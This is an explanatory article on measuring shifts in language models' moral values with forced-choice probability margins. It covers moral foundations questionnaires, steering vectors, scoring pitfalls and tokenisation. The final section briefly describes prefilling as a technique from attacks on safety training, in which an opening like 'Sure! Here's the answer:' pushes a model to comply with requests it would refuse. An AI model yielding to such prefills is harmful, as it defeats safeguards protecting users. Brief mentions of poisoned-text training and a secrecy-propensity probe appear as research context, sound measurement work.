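# Measuring value change in language models with forced-choice probability margins

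## Moral values, forced choices and token probabilities

A forced-choice probability margin measures how strongly a language model favours one of two fixed answers to a question. Researchers often use it to find out whether an intervention, such as further training, has changed a model's values. They write a question whose two answers appeal to different moral concerns, then record the probability the model gives to each answer before and after the intervention.

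For example, a member of your sports club has beaten up a stranger, and the police ask what you saw. Option A is to tell them, which protects the stranger from further harm. Option B is to keep quiet, which is loyal to the group. The model must answer with one letter. Before the intervention, it gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.10. Afterwards, it gives them 0.75 and 0.25. A is still the more likely answer, but the odds against B have fallen from 9:1 to 3:1. The margin is the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the alternative. If B is the target, the margin has risen from about −2.2 to about −1.1 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the margin shift is +1.1 nats. The model may now give loyalty more weight, or the intervention may only have made it more likely to write the letter B, whatever B stood for.

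### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. All tokens share the same denominator, so the relative probability of any two depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "A" is 2.2 higher than that of "B", then "A" is about nine times as probable, whatever the other logits are. In ordinary use, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To measure a margin, a researcher reads the probabilities before the software picks a token.

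A base model has only learned to predict text. Given the question about the sports club, it may continue with another question as readily as with an answer. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes how rewarding the answers that people like can teach a model to agree with statements in general, as well as changing its values. Some models have endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

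Researchers who measure margins before and after an intervention mostly intervene in one of two ways. Steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it runs. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, writes the operation in one line:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Researchers add a vector with direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ and strength $\alpha$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. They have found the direction in several ways. Shi trained a simple classifier to tell questions about rules from questions about consequences and took the direction from its weights. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, ran a model on a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted one set of activations from the other.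 A common variant averages over many pairs. Removing the vector restores the original model.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights themselves through further training, so its effects persist. The same calculation works for both interventions, and for subjects other than morality. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of models that continue training on poisoned text, defines a model's "belief" as the log-likelihood of the correct answer minus that of a false alternative, and tracks this difference through training.

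### The values behind the options

A researcher needs a list of values to label option B the loyal one. Many researchers take theirs from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. They compared morality to taste. All humans have the same few taste receptors, yet cultures have built very different cuisines on them. Haidt and Joseph looked for moral "taste receptors" that might underlie different cultures' moralities in the same way. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) lists five, each paired with its violation.

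| Foundation | Violation | Concern | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Protecting the vulnerable | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Cheating | Sustaining cooperation | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Holding groups together | Binding |
| Authority | Subversion | Keeping hierarchies in order | Binding |
| Sanctity (or purity) | Degradation | Preserving purity | Binding |

The individualizing foundations concern protecting individuals from harm and unfair treatment, while the binding foundations concern preserving groups and institutions. The theory is popular partly because this split relates to political differences. In the four studies of *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other foundations, and conservatives drew on all five more evenly. The sports-club question sets care, an individualizing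 foundation, against loyalty, a binding one.

Graham and colleagues stress that their theory describes what people moralise about and does not judge who is right, so a shift from care towards loyalty does not in itself make a model worse. The list of foundations is also open to revision. Using data from 25 populations, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (by Atari, Haidt and colleagues; "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) splits fairness into equality, meaning equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, meaning rewards that match merit or effort. This matters when writing forced-choice items because an option that gives the harder worker a bigger bonus is fair by the standard of proportionality but unfair by that of equality. A "fairness" margin built on such options could therefore move in either direction for the same underlying change.

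### Why researchers use margins

The first studies of this kind treated the model much like a survey respondent. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 and PaLM answer the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. Other researchers were comparing two answers directly at least as early. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which Arora and colleagues rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap and subtracted the logits of two possible fillers. This difference is a margin, but the resulting scores mostly had very low correlations with human answers.

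Andersen and Dichas first asked their models for a single digit and searched the output for it. One Norwegian model wrote prose instead, and a small Qwen model mostly repeated one digit. They switched to reading the probabilities of the six permitted digits, which made repeated runs unnecessary because the average over many sampled answers would only converge on the value those probabilities already give. The method also does not require a judge, whereas scoring an essay for loyalty requires a person or another model to decide how loyal it is, and both make mistakes and have biases.

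The main advantage of the margin, however, is its sensitivity. Suppose steering raises the probability of an answer from 0.001 to 0.003. In a thousand sampled runs, the answer would appear about three times instead of once, which hardly anyone would notice, but the margin would move by 1.1 nats, as much as in the sports-club example. Such lopsided probabilities are common. In Shi's data, the "acceptable" answers had a probability below 0.1 on 59 percent of the benchmark questions, and Shi used logit differences because shifts in probability would have been negligible there. Recording only the chosen answer can also miss gradual change. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that forced-choice answers to personality questions jumped at unevenly spaced thresholds while the steering strength rose smoothly. A margin can measure the movement between the jumps.

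Because it is so sensitive, a margin can move without any change in what a user would call a choice. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of traits that pass into a model through a judge's scores, reports a case in which the log-odds between two animals shifted by 0.121 on questions whose outcome was already settled. Only the order in which the model mentioned the animals changed.

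### Reliability and validity

In psychology, reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when irrelevant conditions of measurement change. Lin gives the example of an unreliable thermometer that reads 98.6, then 103.2, then 95.1 degrees Fahrenheit for the same healthy person. For a forced-choice item, the irrelevant conditions include the names of the options. Lin cites an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. Low reliability also limits the correlations that later studies can find, because a measure's correlation with another variable cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured outcome.

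Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. Lin's second thermometer example shows why reliability is not enough. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but that reading provides almost no information about the water. Likewise, if a model answers B to every question, its answers are consistent but provide almost no information about loyalty.

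Part of the evidence for validity comes from comparing scores. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related thing. For example, Atari and colleagues note that people with high care scores on the original questionnaire also tend to score high on empathy. Discriminant evidence is separation from measures of different things. Among the 1,282 Norwegians whose answers Andersen and Dichas used for comparison, fairness and authority scores correlated at only 0.08, but loyalty and authority correlated at 0.67, so separation is a matter of degree even in people. A rise in a model's authority scores after steering towards loyalty would therefore not be very surprising, but an equal rise in its fairness scores would need explaining. These correlations are across people, though, and an intervention on a single model may not reproduce them.

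Lin also sets out a stricter condition from Borsboom and colleagues, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. In an experiment on a model, the researcher controls the intervention and can see the score respond, so the experiment can show that the added vector or extra training changed the probability of answer B. It doesn't show whether the intervention did this by changing anything in the model that deserves to be called loyalty.

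### What a margin shift might show

A change in the margin may reflect only a change in answering habits. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), a study of small models adapted to individual people's texts, reviews evidence that models prefer particular option labels regardless of content. Andersen and Dichas encountered a crude case themselves, in which one model almost always gave the digit 1 until they ended the prompt with the Norwegian for "Answer:". If steering only adds 1.1 to the logit of the letter B, the margin for loyalty rises by 1.1 nats when loyalty is option B and falls by 1.1 nats when it is option A. Asking the question in both orders reveals this effect, and averaging the two margins cancels it. Other habits can still affect the average. Keeping quiet about the beating is also the option of doing nothing, so an intervention that made the model more passive would look like increased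 loyalty in either order.

If a margin shift instead reflects a change in choices about values, it should stay with the loyal option when the answer labels are swapped. It should also appear in questions about families, employers and countries as well as sports clubs, including some where loyalty requires action, and it should be smaller where loyalty is not at stake. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test, building steering vectors from short moral vignettes and checking whether they affect answers to a separate questionnaire. Even a shift that passes such tests could have a modest interpretation. Shi, whose vectors separate rule-framed from consequence-framed questions, writes that a model with such activations has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

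When people say that a model's values have changed, they usually mean that its behaviour has changed broadly, including the advice it gives, the stories it writes and the actions it takes when working on its own. A margin doesn't measure any of this behaviour, because it comes from a question with its answers supplied. It may not even predict the model's own written answer to the same question. *From Retrieval to Weights* cites findings that the option with the highest first-token probability frequently differs from the one the model then gives in text, and more often in models that follow instructions poorly. The gap can be wider still between questionnaires and open-ended tasks. Lin describes a model that could score low on extraversion yet write highly extraverted responses to open-ended vignettes.

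Abdulhai and colleagues made an early attempt to check behaviour directly. They prompted GPT-3 to stress one moral foundation or another, then asked it to donate to the charity Save the Children. The prompts affected the donations, but the model surprisingly gave 39 percent less when prompted to stress care than when prompted to stress loyalty.

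## How the moral choices are written

The options in a moral forced-choice item often come from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Respondents rate one statement or act at a time and can rate all of them highly. A model that must choose between two options cannot rate both highly, so turning ratings into choices changes what the answers can show.

### Questionnaires and vignettes

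The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, now called MFQ-1, devotes six of its 30 questions to each foundation. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as "whether or not some people were treated differently from others", is to their judgments of right and wrong. In the second half, they rate how much they agree with statements, for example that people should not do disgusting things even when no one suffers. A foundation's score is the average of its six answers.

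Atari and colleagues replaced all the questions in 2023. They wrote 116 candidate statements, tested them in several countries and kept 36, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In this version, the MFQ-2, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One proportionality statement is "people who are more hardworking should end up with more money". Scores for equality and proportionality correlated at only 0.21 on average across 19 populations, which supports treating them as separate foundations. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four language models in eight languages and averaged their answers by foundation.

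The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, describe particular acts instead of principles. Each of the 132 vignettes is a sentence of 14 to 17 words that begins "You see". *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used 21 of them and gives several examples, including a zoo trainer jabbing a dolphin to make it entertain customers (care), a boy skipping to the front of a queue because his friend works there (fairness), and the US ambassador joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). Respondents rate each act from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", and researchers average the ratings for each foundation.

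The developers also asked roughly 30 people per vignette why the act was wrong. They kept a vignette only if at least 60 percent chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20 percent chose any other single foundation. They set the care vignettes among strangers to keep loyalty out of them. They based the fairness vignettes on cheating and free riding, so a fairness option from this set is closer to proportionality than to equality.

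### Disputes over the foundations

Averaging answers by foundation makes sense only if the questions for each foundation measure the same thing. Psychologists check this with factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across people. To compare countries, they also need measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same level of concern for a foundation give similar answers wherever they live.

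The MFQ-1 has often done badly on both counts. Atari and colleagues review studies in which the five-factor model fell short of the usual standards of fit, and in which the care and fairness scales were especially unreliable outside the West. One of these studies tested a 20-question short form in 27 countries. In all nine countries that the researchers tried first, the model implied a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. Such a correlation is impossible, and it suggests that the data contain fewer than five separate factors.

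Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), however, found support for the theory. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, they tested the short form in 30 societies and found evidence for at least five foundations, although the questions did not measure them equally well everywhere. The theory's founders left their list open to revision and expected cultures to differ. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* presents this variation as the theory's main subject and notes that purity and loyalty matter much more in countries such as Egypt and Morocco than in rich Western ones.

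The MFQ-2 is more reliable, but purity remains a weak point. Atari and colleagues accepted a scale as comparable across countries if no more than 25 percent of its parameters differed. For purity, 39.5 percent of the intercepts (the answers expected at a given level of concern) differed. Loyalty passed narrowly, at 24.6 percent. The researchers also cautioned, as quoted in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), that they reached only people educated enough to complete an online survey. Some critics say that the theory itself fails to capture the moral domain. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) mentions this criticism and a rival theory, Morality as Cooperation.

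For someone writing forced-choice items, the results for single statements matter as much as the number of factors. One MFQ-2 loyalty statement is that a sports team gets its strength from its members' loyalty to each other. In the factor analysis, its loading (the strength of its link to a factor) was 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority. So an option that appears to be about loyalty can behave more like a measure of authority. The same statements may group differently in a language model, and the model may be able to identify what they test.

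### From ratings to pairs

To test whether an intervention makes a model weigh loyalty more heavily against care, a researcher picks one violation of each, such as the ambassador's joke and the jabbed dolphin, and asks the model which is worse. Choosing the joke counts towards loyalty. The researcher should select the acts carefully so that each violates only one foundation, as far as possible. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* points out that a single act can violate several at once.

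The two violations should also be about equally severe. On a scale from 0 to 4, the people who tested the vignettes rated loyalty violations 2.0 on average and sanctity violations 2.8, so in a random pair from these two foundations the sanctity violation will usually be more severe. This difference cancels out of the margin shift if the intervention leaves it unchanged, but not if the intervention merely makes the model less decisive. If all margins were halved, for example, a pair with a margin of 4 nats would drop to 2, which would look like a large shift towards the milder violation, while an evenly matched pair would stay at zero.

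Human ratings are only a rough guide to how severely a model will rate a violation. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek V-3, on 90 of the vignettes. On average, the models rated fairness violations the most wrong, at 2.86, and loyalty violations the least wrong, at 1.50. A model may therefore rate a sanctity violation and a loyalty violation very differently even if people find them equally bad. It is safer to match acts on the model's own ratings, or to keep the pairs whose margin is close to zero before the intervention.

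The vignettes are already nearly uniform in length, so length is easier to match than social desirability, or how good an answer sounds. Post-training rewards answers that people like, so a model may pick the better-sounding option whatever value it represents. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, argue that forced-choice tests resist faking only if respondents cannot spot a best answer. This is a reason to pair two violations or two good deeds, never one of each. Bürkner and colleagues add that desirability depends on the setting (being talkative suits a salesperson better than an auditor) and on the other options shown. It therefore makes sense to have people rate the finished pairs as well as the separate sentences.

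Finally, the researcher uses some of the vignettes as controls. These describe conventional violations, which are odd but not immoral, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. People gave them an average wrongness of 0.2. If an intervention meant to increase loyalty also changes the model's choices between two conventional violations, it has probably done something more general, such as changing how the model answers comparisons. A conventional violation can also be paired with the ambassador's joke as a nearly neutral alternative. But that pair is lopsided by design, so a change in the model's decisiveness would affect it strongly.

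### What people choose

People have answered questions of this kind too. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, showed random pairs drawn from 74 vignettes to 1,598 people in the UK and 2,375 in the US. Each person made six comparisons, saying which act was worse or that the two were about the same. The researchers did not match the acts on severity. Instead, they estimated it with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every act $j$ a severity $\alpha_j$ and explains each choice by the difference between two severities. Without the "about the same" answer, the model is

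$$\log\frac{P(j\text{ is worse})}{P(k\text{ is worse})}=\alpha_j-\alpha_k$$

If one act has a severity of 1.0 and another 0.2, people should choose the first about 2.2 times as often as the second. The left-hand side has the same form as a margin, but researchers have to estimate it for people from many choices. The equation assumes that one severity per act explains all comparisons involving that act, which may not hold for a model that ranks foundations inconsistently.

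Blumenau and Lauderdale then split each severity into an average for the foundation and a remainder for the particular act. The foundation explained 37 percent of the variation in the UK and 31 percent in the US. The rest, about two-thirds, came from the particular acts, so a score built on a few pairs per foundation would depend heavily on which acts the researcher chose.

In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of statements from the MFQ-1. Both experiments used pairs, so their results differ because of the material, not the choice format.

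| | Concrete acts | Abstract statements |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations ranked highest | Care, fairness and sanctity | Care and fairness |
| Correlation between left and right (US) | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Correlation between strong liberals and strong conservatives (US) | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Blumenau and Lauderdale conclude that liberals and conservatives differ more in how they describe their morality than in how they judge particular acts. They concede that sanctity may rank high only because the sanctity vignettes were unusually severe. The agreement between left and right is harder to explain this way, since both sides judged the same acts. But some of that agreement probably arises because the acts varied widely in severity, and people with quite different values can agree that a grave act is worse than a trivial one. Differences in values are easier to detect in closely matched pairs.

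The contrast is a reason not to mix the two kinds of material in a study of language models, because an intervention could change which principles a model endorses without changing which acts it condemns.

### Scores that sum to zero

A choice between two foundations counts for one and against the other. To score a foundation, a researcher can average all its margins, treating each as positive if it favours that foundation and negative if it favours the other. If every foundation is paired with every other equally often, the scores sum to zero. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that every respondent has the same total.

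Suppose a model's concern for each of three foundations has the strength shown below, in nats. Each margin is the difference between two strengths, and the researcher sees only the margins.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Care − fairness | Care − loyalty | Fairness − loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Care rises by 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fairness and loyalty fall by 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
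| All three rise by 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Before the intervention, the scores are 1.5 for care, 0 for fairness and −1.5 for loyalty. If care rises by 1, they become 2.5, −0.5 and −2. Fairness appears to have fallen, although it did not change. The scores would be the same if care did not change and the other two foundations each fell by 1, so adding more pairs of this kind cannot show whether the model values care more or values the other two less. If all three rise by the same amount, the scores do not change.

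The constraint also distorts correlations between foundations. Take $k$ scales with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar r$, measured across many respondents (or many models). Their total never varies, so its variance is zero:

$$k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\bar r\sigma^2=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\bar r=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With five foundations, the average correlation between scores has to be −0.25, even if the five underlying concerns are unrelated or rise and fall together. Some pairs can correlate positively, but others must then correlate more negatively. A negative correlation between care and loyalty scores is therefore poor evidence that a model trades one off against the other. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) explains that the covariances of the five scores with any outside variable must sum to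 zero. If care scores rise with some measure of helpfulness, the scores for at least one other foundation have to fall as that measure rises.

### Recovering the missing level

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the scoring for these problems, not the choices. They recommend a Thurstonian item response model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model each option has a utility, or attractiveness, and the respondent picks the option with the higher one. The utility of option $i$ is

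$$t_i=\mu_i+\lambda_i\eta_a+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the option's average appeal, $\eta_a$ is the respondent's level on trait $a$, $\lambda_i$ is the strength and direction of the link between them, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. If two options have loadings of +1 on care and loyalty, the choice depends on care minus loyalty, and a rise of 1 in both cancels out. If the second option has a loading of −1, the choice depends on care plus loyalty, and the same rise moves the difference in utility by 2. Mixing the two kinds of pair can therefore reveal the overall level.

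This remedy works poorly for moral choices, because an option that becomes less attractive as loyalty rises will usually be disloyal, and it will look like the wrong answer next to a caring option. Bürkner and colleagues make the same point about personality tests, where the options in a mixed pair are no longer matched on desirability. In their simulations without mixed pairs, the estimated scores remained partly ipsative with up to five traits and were accurate only with 30. Moral Foundations Theory has five or six foundations. The method also estimates its parameters from many respondents, whereas a before-and-after test of one model has only two.

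A simpler remedy is to collect absolute ratings of the same acts before and after the intervention. In the three-foundation example, higher wrongness ratings for care violations would suggest that care rose, and lower ratings for fairness and loyalty violations would suggest that those two fell. But ratings bring back the habits that forced choice was meant to remove, such as agreeing with everything or avoiding the ends of the scale. They can also be unstable. Oliver and colleagues had each model rate the vignettes five times in different orders and measured the agreement between rounds, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on loyalty violations was 0.46 for GPT-4 but only 0.05 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also cite a study in which models' ratings did not predict their choices between moral statements. If the ratings are this noisy, the margins support only a relative claim, such as that the model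 gives care more weight relative to fairness and loyalty than before.

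## How token probabilities become a margin

After writing a pair of options, a researcher has to turn the model's probabilities into a single number. If each option has a label one token long, the calculation is short. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the logits of "A" and "B" at the position where the answer begins, and let $Z$ be the softmax denominator:

$$m=\log P(A)-\log P(B)=(z_A-\log Z)-(z_B-\log Z)=z_A-z_B$$

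The shared denominator cancels. The margin also determines how often the model would pick A if it could only write A or B:

$$P(A\mid A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A's share is a logistic function of the margin. The function is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same shift in margin can change A's share by very different amounts. A rise from 0 to 1.1 nats takes the share from 50 to 75 percent, but a rise from 5 to 6.1 nats takes it only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent.

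Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, call this difference in logits "propensity". They computed steering vectors in a small Gemma model, mapped them into a larger one, and checked whether they worked as well as vectors computed in the larger model. In one example, the model is asked whether it would say that it achieves its goals better by being secretive, and steering should move its answer from yes to no. On most tasks, the propensities under the two kinds of vector correlated highly.

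### Probability outside the listed options

Cancelling the denominator also discards information. The two cases below have the same margin.

| P(A) | P(B) | Probability on other answers | Margin (nats) | A's share of A and B | Possible range of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 20% | 1.10 | 75% | 0.41 to 1.39 |
| 0.006 | 0.002 | 99.2% | 1.10 | 75% | −5.11 to 6.21 |

In the first case, the model usually answers with one of the two letters. In the second, it almost always writes something else, such as a refusal or the start of a sentence. The last column shows the range of possible margins if this other text were counted as A or B in different words. In the first case, giving all the remaining probability to B would lower the margin to log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, and giving it all to A would raise it to 1.39. In the second case, the margin could be positive or negative.

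*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simpler test for whether other answers could change which option wins. They cannot if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The first case passes, since 0.20 is less than 0.40, and the second fails badly. Even when a case passes, the size of the margin remains uncertain.

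Suppose the first row describes a model before steering and the second row the same model afterwards. The margin shift is zero, although the model has almost stopped answering the question. Researchers should therefore report the probability on the listed options, P(A) + P(B), beside every margin, before and after the intervention.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) takes a similar approach to test whether models follow pre-filled suggestions in resource-sharing games. It adds up the probabilities of all valid answers and excludes conditions where the total is below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. The same threshold would suit margins, but if steering towards loyalty makes a model refuse the hardest loyalty questions, excluding those questions leaves an unrepresentative set. Researchers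 should report how many items failed the threshold, and whether they failed before or after the intervention.

### Which tokens count as an answer

Even a one-letter label can correspond to several tokens. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35, and "D" with a space in front of it is token 423. The model will probably produce the version with the space if the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the bare letter if the prompt ends with a space after the colon.

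*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two conventions on 15 models and finds that published research is split between them. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 61.5 percent when the space was part of the prompt and 63.9 percent when it was attached to the letter. The largest difference, on another benchmark, was over 11 percent. The choice also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. Accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, so the choice could affect margins on many more questions.

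*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with questions about values. Some models, such as Bloomz, put more probability on the answer letters with a leading space than on those without one. Switching between the two sets of tokens could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026), a study of words that signal a turn in a model's reasoning, merges the forms of "wait" with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of tokens that count as A and B, the margin becomes

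$$m=\log\sum_{t\in T_A}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in T_B}e^{z_t}$$

The denominator still cancels, because all the tokens compete for the same position.

Counting too many tokens as answers causes a different error. "A" is also an English word, so a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" can be counted as a choice of A. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* and call the error misinterpretation. Few sentences begin with the word "B", so the error favours whichever value is labelled A. Asking each question in both orders removes the part of the error that is the same in each order.

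The margin depends on where the researcher reads the probabilities as well as on which tokens they compare. Post-trained models have learned to reply inside a chat template, in which special markers show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The researcher should put the question in the user's message and read the probabilities at the start of the reply. Without the markers, the model may continue the text of the question instead of answering it.

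Even with the template, the label may not be the first token the model generates. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models always began with a space token, and that Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:". Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the first position therefore meant comparing two tokens that the models almost never produced there. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the measured answers slightly more robust.

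### Scoring the text of an option

Researchers can avoid labels by scoring the words of the option themselves. The log-likelihood of an option $y$ with $T$ tokens, after a prompt $x$, is a sum:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Each token has its own position and its own softmax denominator, so the difference between two options no longer reduces to a difference between two logits. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies this kind of scoring to the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in dozens of countries. For each question, it extracts the likelihood of every permitted answer and rescales these likelihoods to sum to 1.

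Summing log-probabilities penalises longer options, because each extra token can only lower the total. If every token has a probability of 0.5, an option with three tokens scores −2.08 and an option with six scores −4.16. The shorter option scores 2.08 nats higher, although both have the same probability per token.

Dividing by $T$ removes this penalty. The result is closely related to perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. But *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) notes that perplexity still depends on length and punctuation. Averaging can also reverse a preference. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and the other has four tokens, the first with a probability of 0.02 and the rest almost certain to follow it. The first option is ten times as likely, so it scores 2.3 nats higher on the sum, but it scores 0.6 nats lower on the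 average because the three near-certain tokens raise the second option's average.

Synonyms distort both versions. Holtzman, West and colleagues pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that different wordings of an answer, such as "computer" and "PC", share a limited amount of probability. In the sports-club question, "keep quiet", "say nothing" and "stay silent" all describe the same choice. If the researcher scores only "keep quiet", the model will seem less loyal than it is.

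Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing an option's probability after the question with its probability in the same kind of task without the particular question. In logarithms, the score is

$$s(y)=\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y\mid x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is a generic prompt. The correction could be especially useful after steering. A loyalty vector may make words about loyalty more likely in any context, and that general increase would appear in both terms and largely cancel. For this to work, the researcher has to recompute the second term with the vector switched on. Scores based on whole candidate replies, which are longer still, face the same problems of length and wording.

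### Expected ratings

On a rating scale, the usual score is the average rating weighted by probability:

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_k k\,P(k)}{\sum_k P(k)}$$

In their Norwegian study, Andersen and Dichas turn the probabilities of six digits into a single rating by averaging the digits, weighted by probability. The score is in scale points and doesn't show how the probability is spread. A model that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 has the same score as one that always gives 3.

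An expected rating is also much less sensitive than a margin. If a model almost always gives a rating of 1, raising the probability of a 5 from 0.001 to 0.003 changes the expected rating by only 0.008 points but the margin by 1.1 nats.

Tokenisation can distort ratings badly. Some tokenisers write numbers digit by digit, so on a scale from 0 to 10 the answer 10 begins with the token "1". If the researcher reads only the first token, a model that is certain of 10 gets a score of 1. Montero-Porras and colleagues, whose games allowed answers from 0 to 30, multiplied the probabilities of successive digits:

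$$P(23)=P(2)\,P(3\mid 2)$$

They counted a single digit as a complete answer only if the model's next token ended the reply.

### First tokens and written answers

Every label-based score assumes that the probabilities at one position reflect the answer the model would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that this assumption often failed in the chat models of the time. They gave six models 414 survey questions about public issues and shuffled the options of each question ten times. They then checked whether the label with the highest first-token probability matched the choice in the written reply, which a trained classifier extracted.

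The first-token answer and the written answer disagreed in 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and in 13.3 percent for the largest (70 billion). Refusals explained much but not all of the disagreement. The smallest model refused to answer up to 51.4 percent of the survey questions. It also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, although its first-token probabilities still produced an answer each time. A margin calculated for those questions would have described a choice that the model never made in writing.

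An example in the prompt could also change the result. When the researchers showed the largest Llama 2 model a sample question with "Answer: C", C became the most likely first token about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent when they only told it to start with a single letter.

These models are now old, and newer evidence is more favourable. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared first-token probabilities with the answers in 100 sampled replies. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the average similarity was 0.980, and no model averaged below 0.960. Their prompts included three worked examples of the format, which all asked for 1 + 1 but varied the correct letter to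 avoid favouring one label.

So a strict format can make first-token probabilities agree with written answers. But this check is a weak test of margins where one answer is far more likely than the other, because a very unlikely answer barely affects Jian and colleagues' measure and would usually be missing from a hundred samples.

### Prefilling the answer

Another way to make the label come first is to write the beginning of the model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. The technique came from attacks on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" can lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Cappelletti and colleagues used it for multiple-choice tests. Their standard opening, placed just after the marker that begins the assistant's reply, was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

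It raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first token was a valid label from 9.5 percent to 99.3 percent. Far fewer different tokens followed a valid label, which suggests that misinterpretation also became rarer. Telling the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options improved accuracy less, and less consistently.

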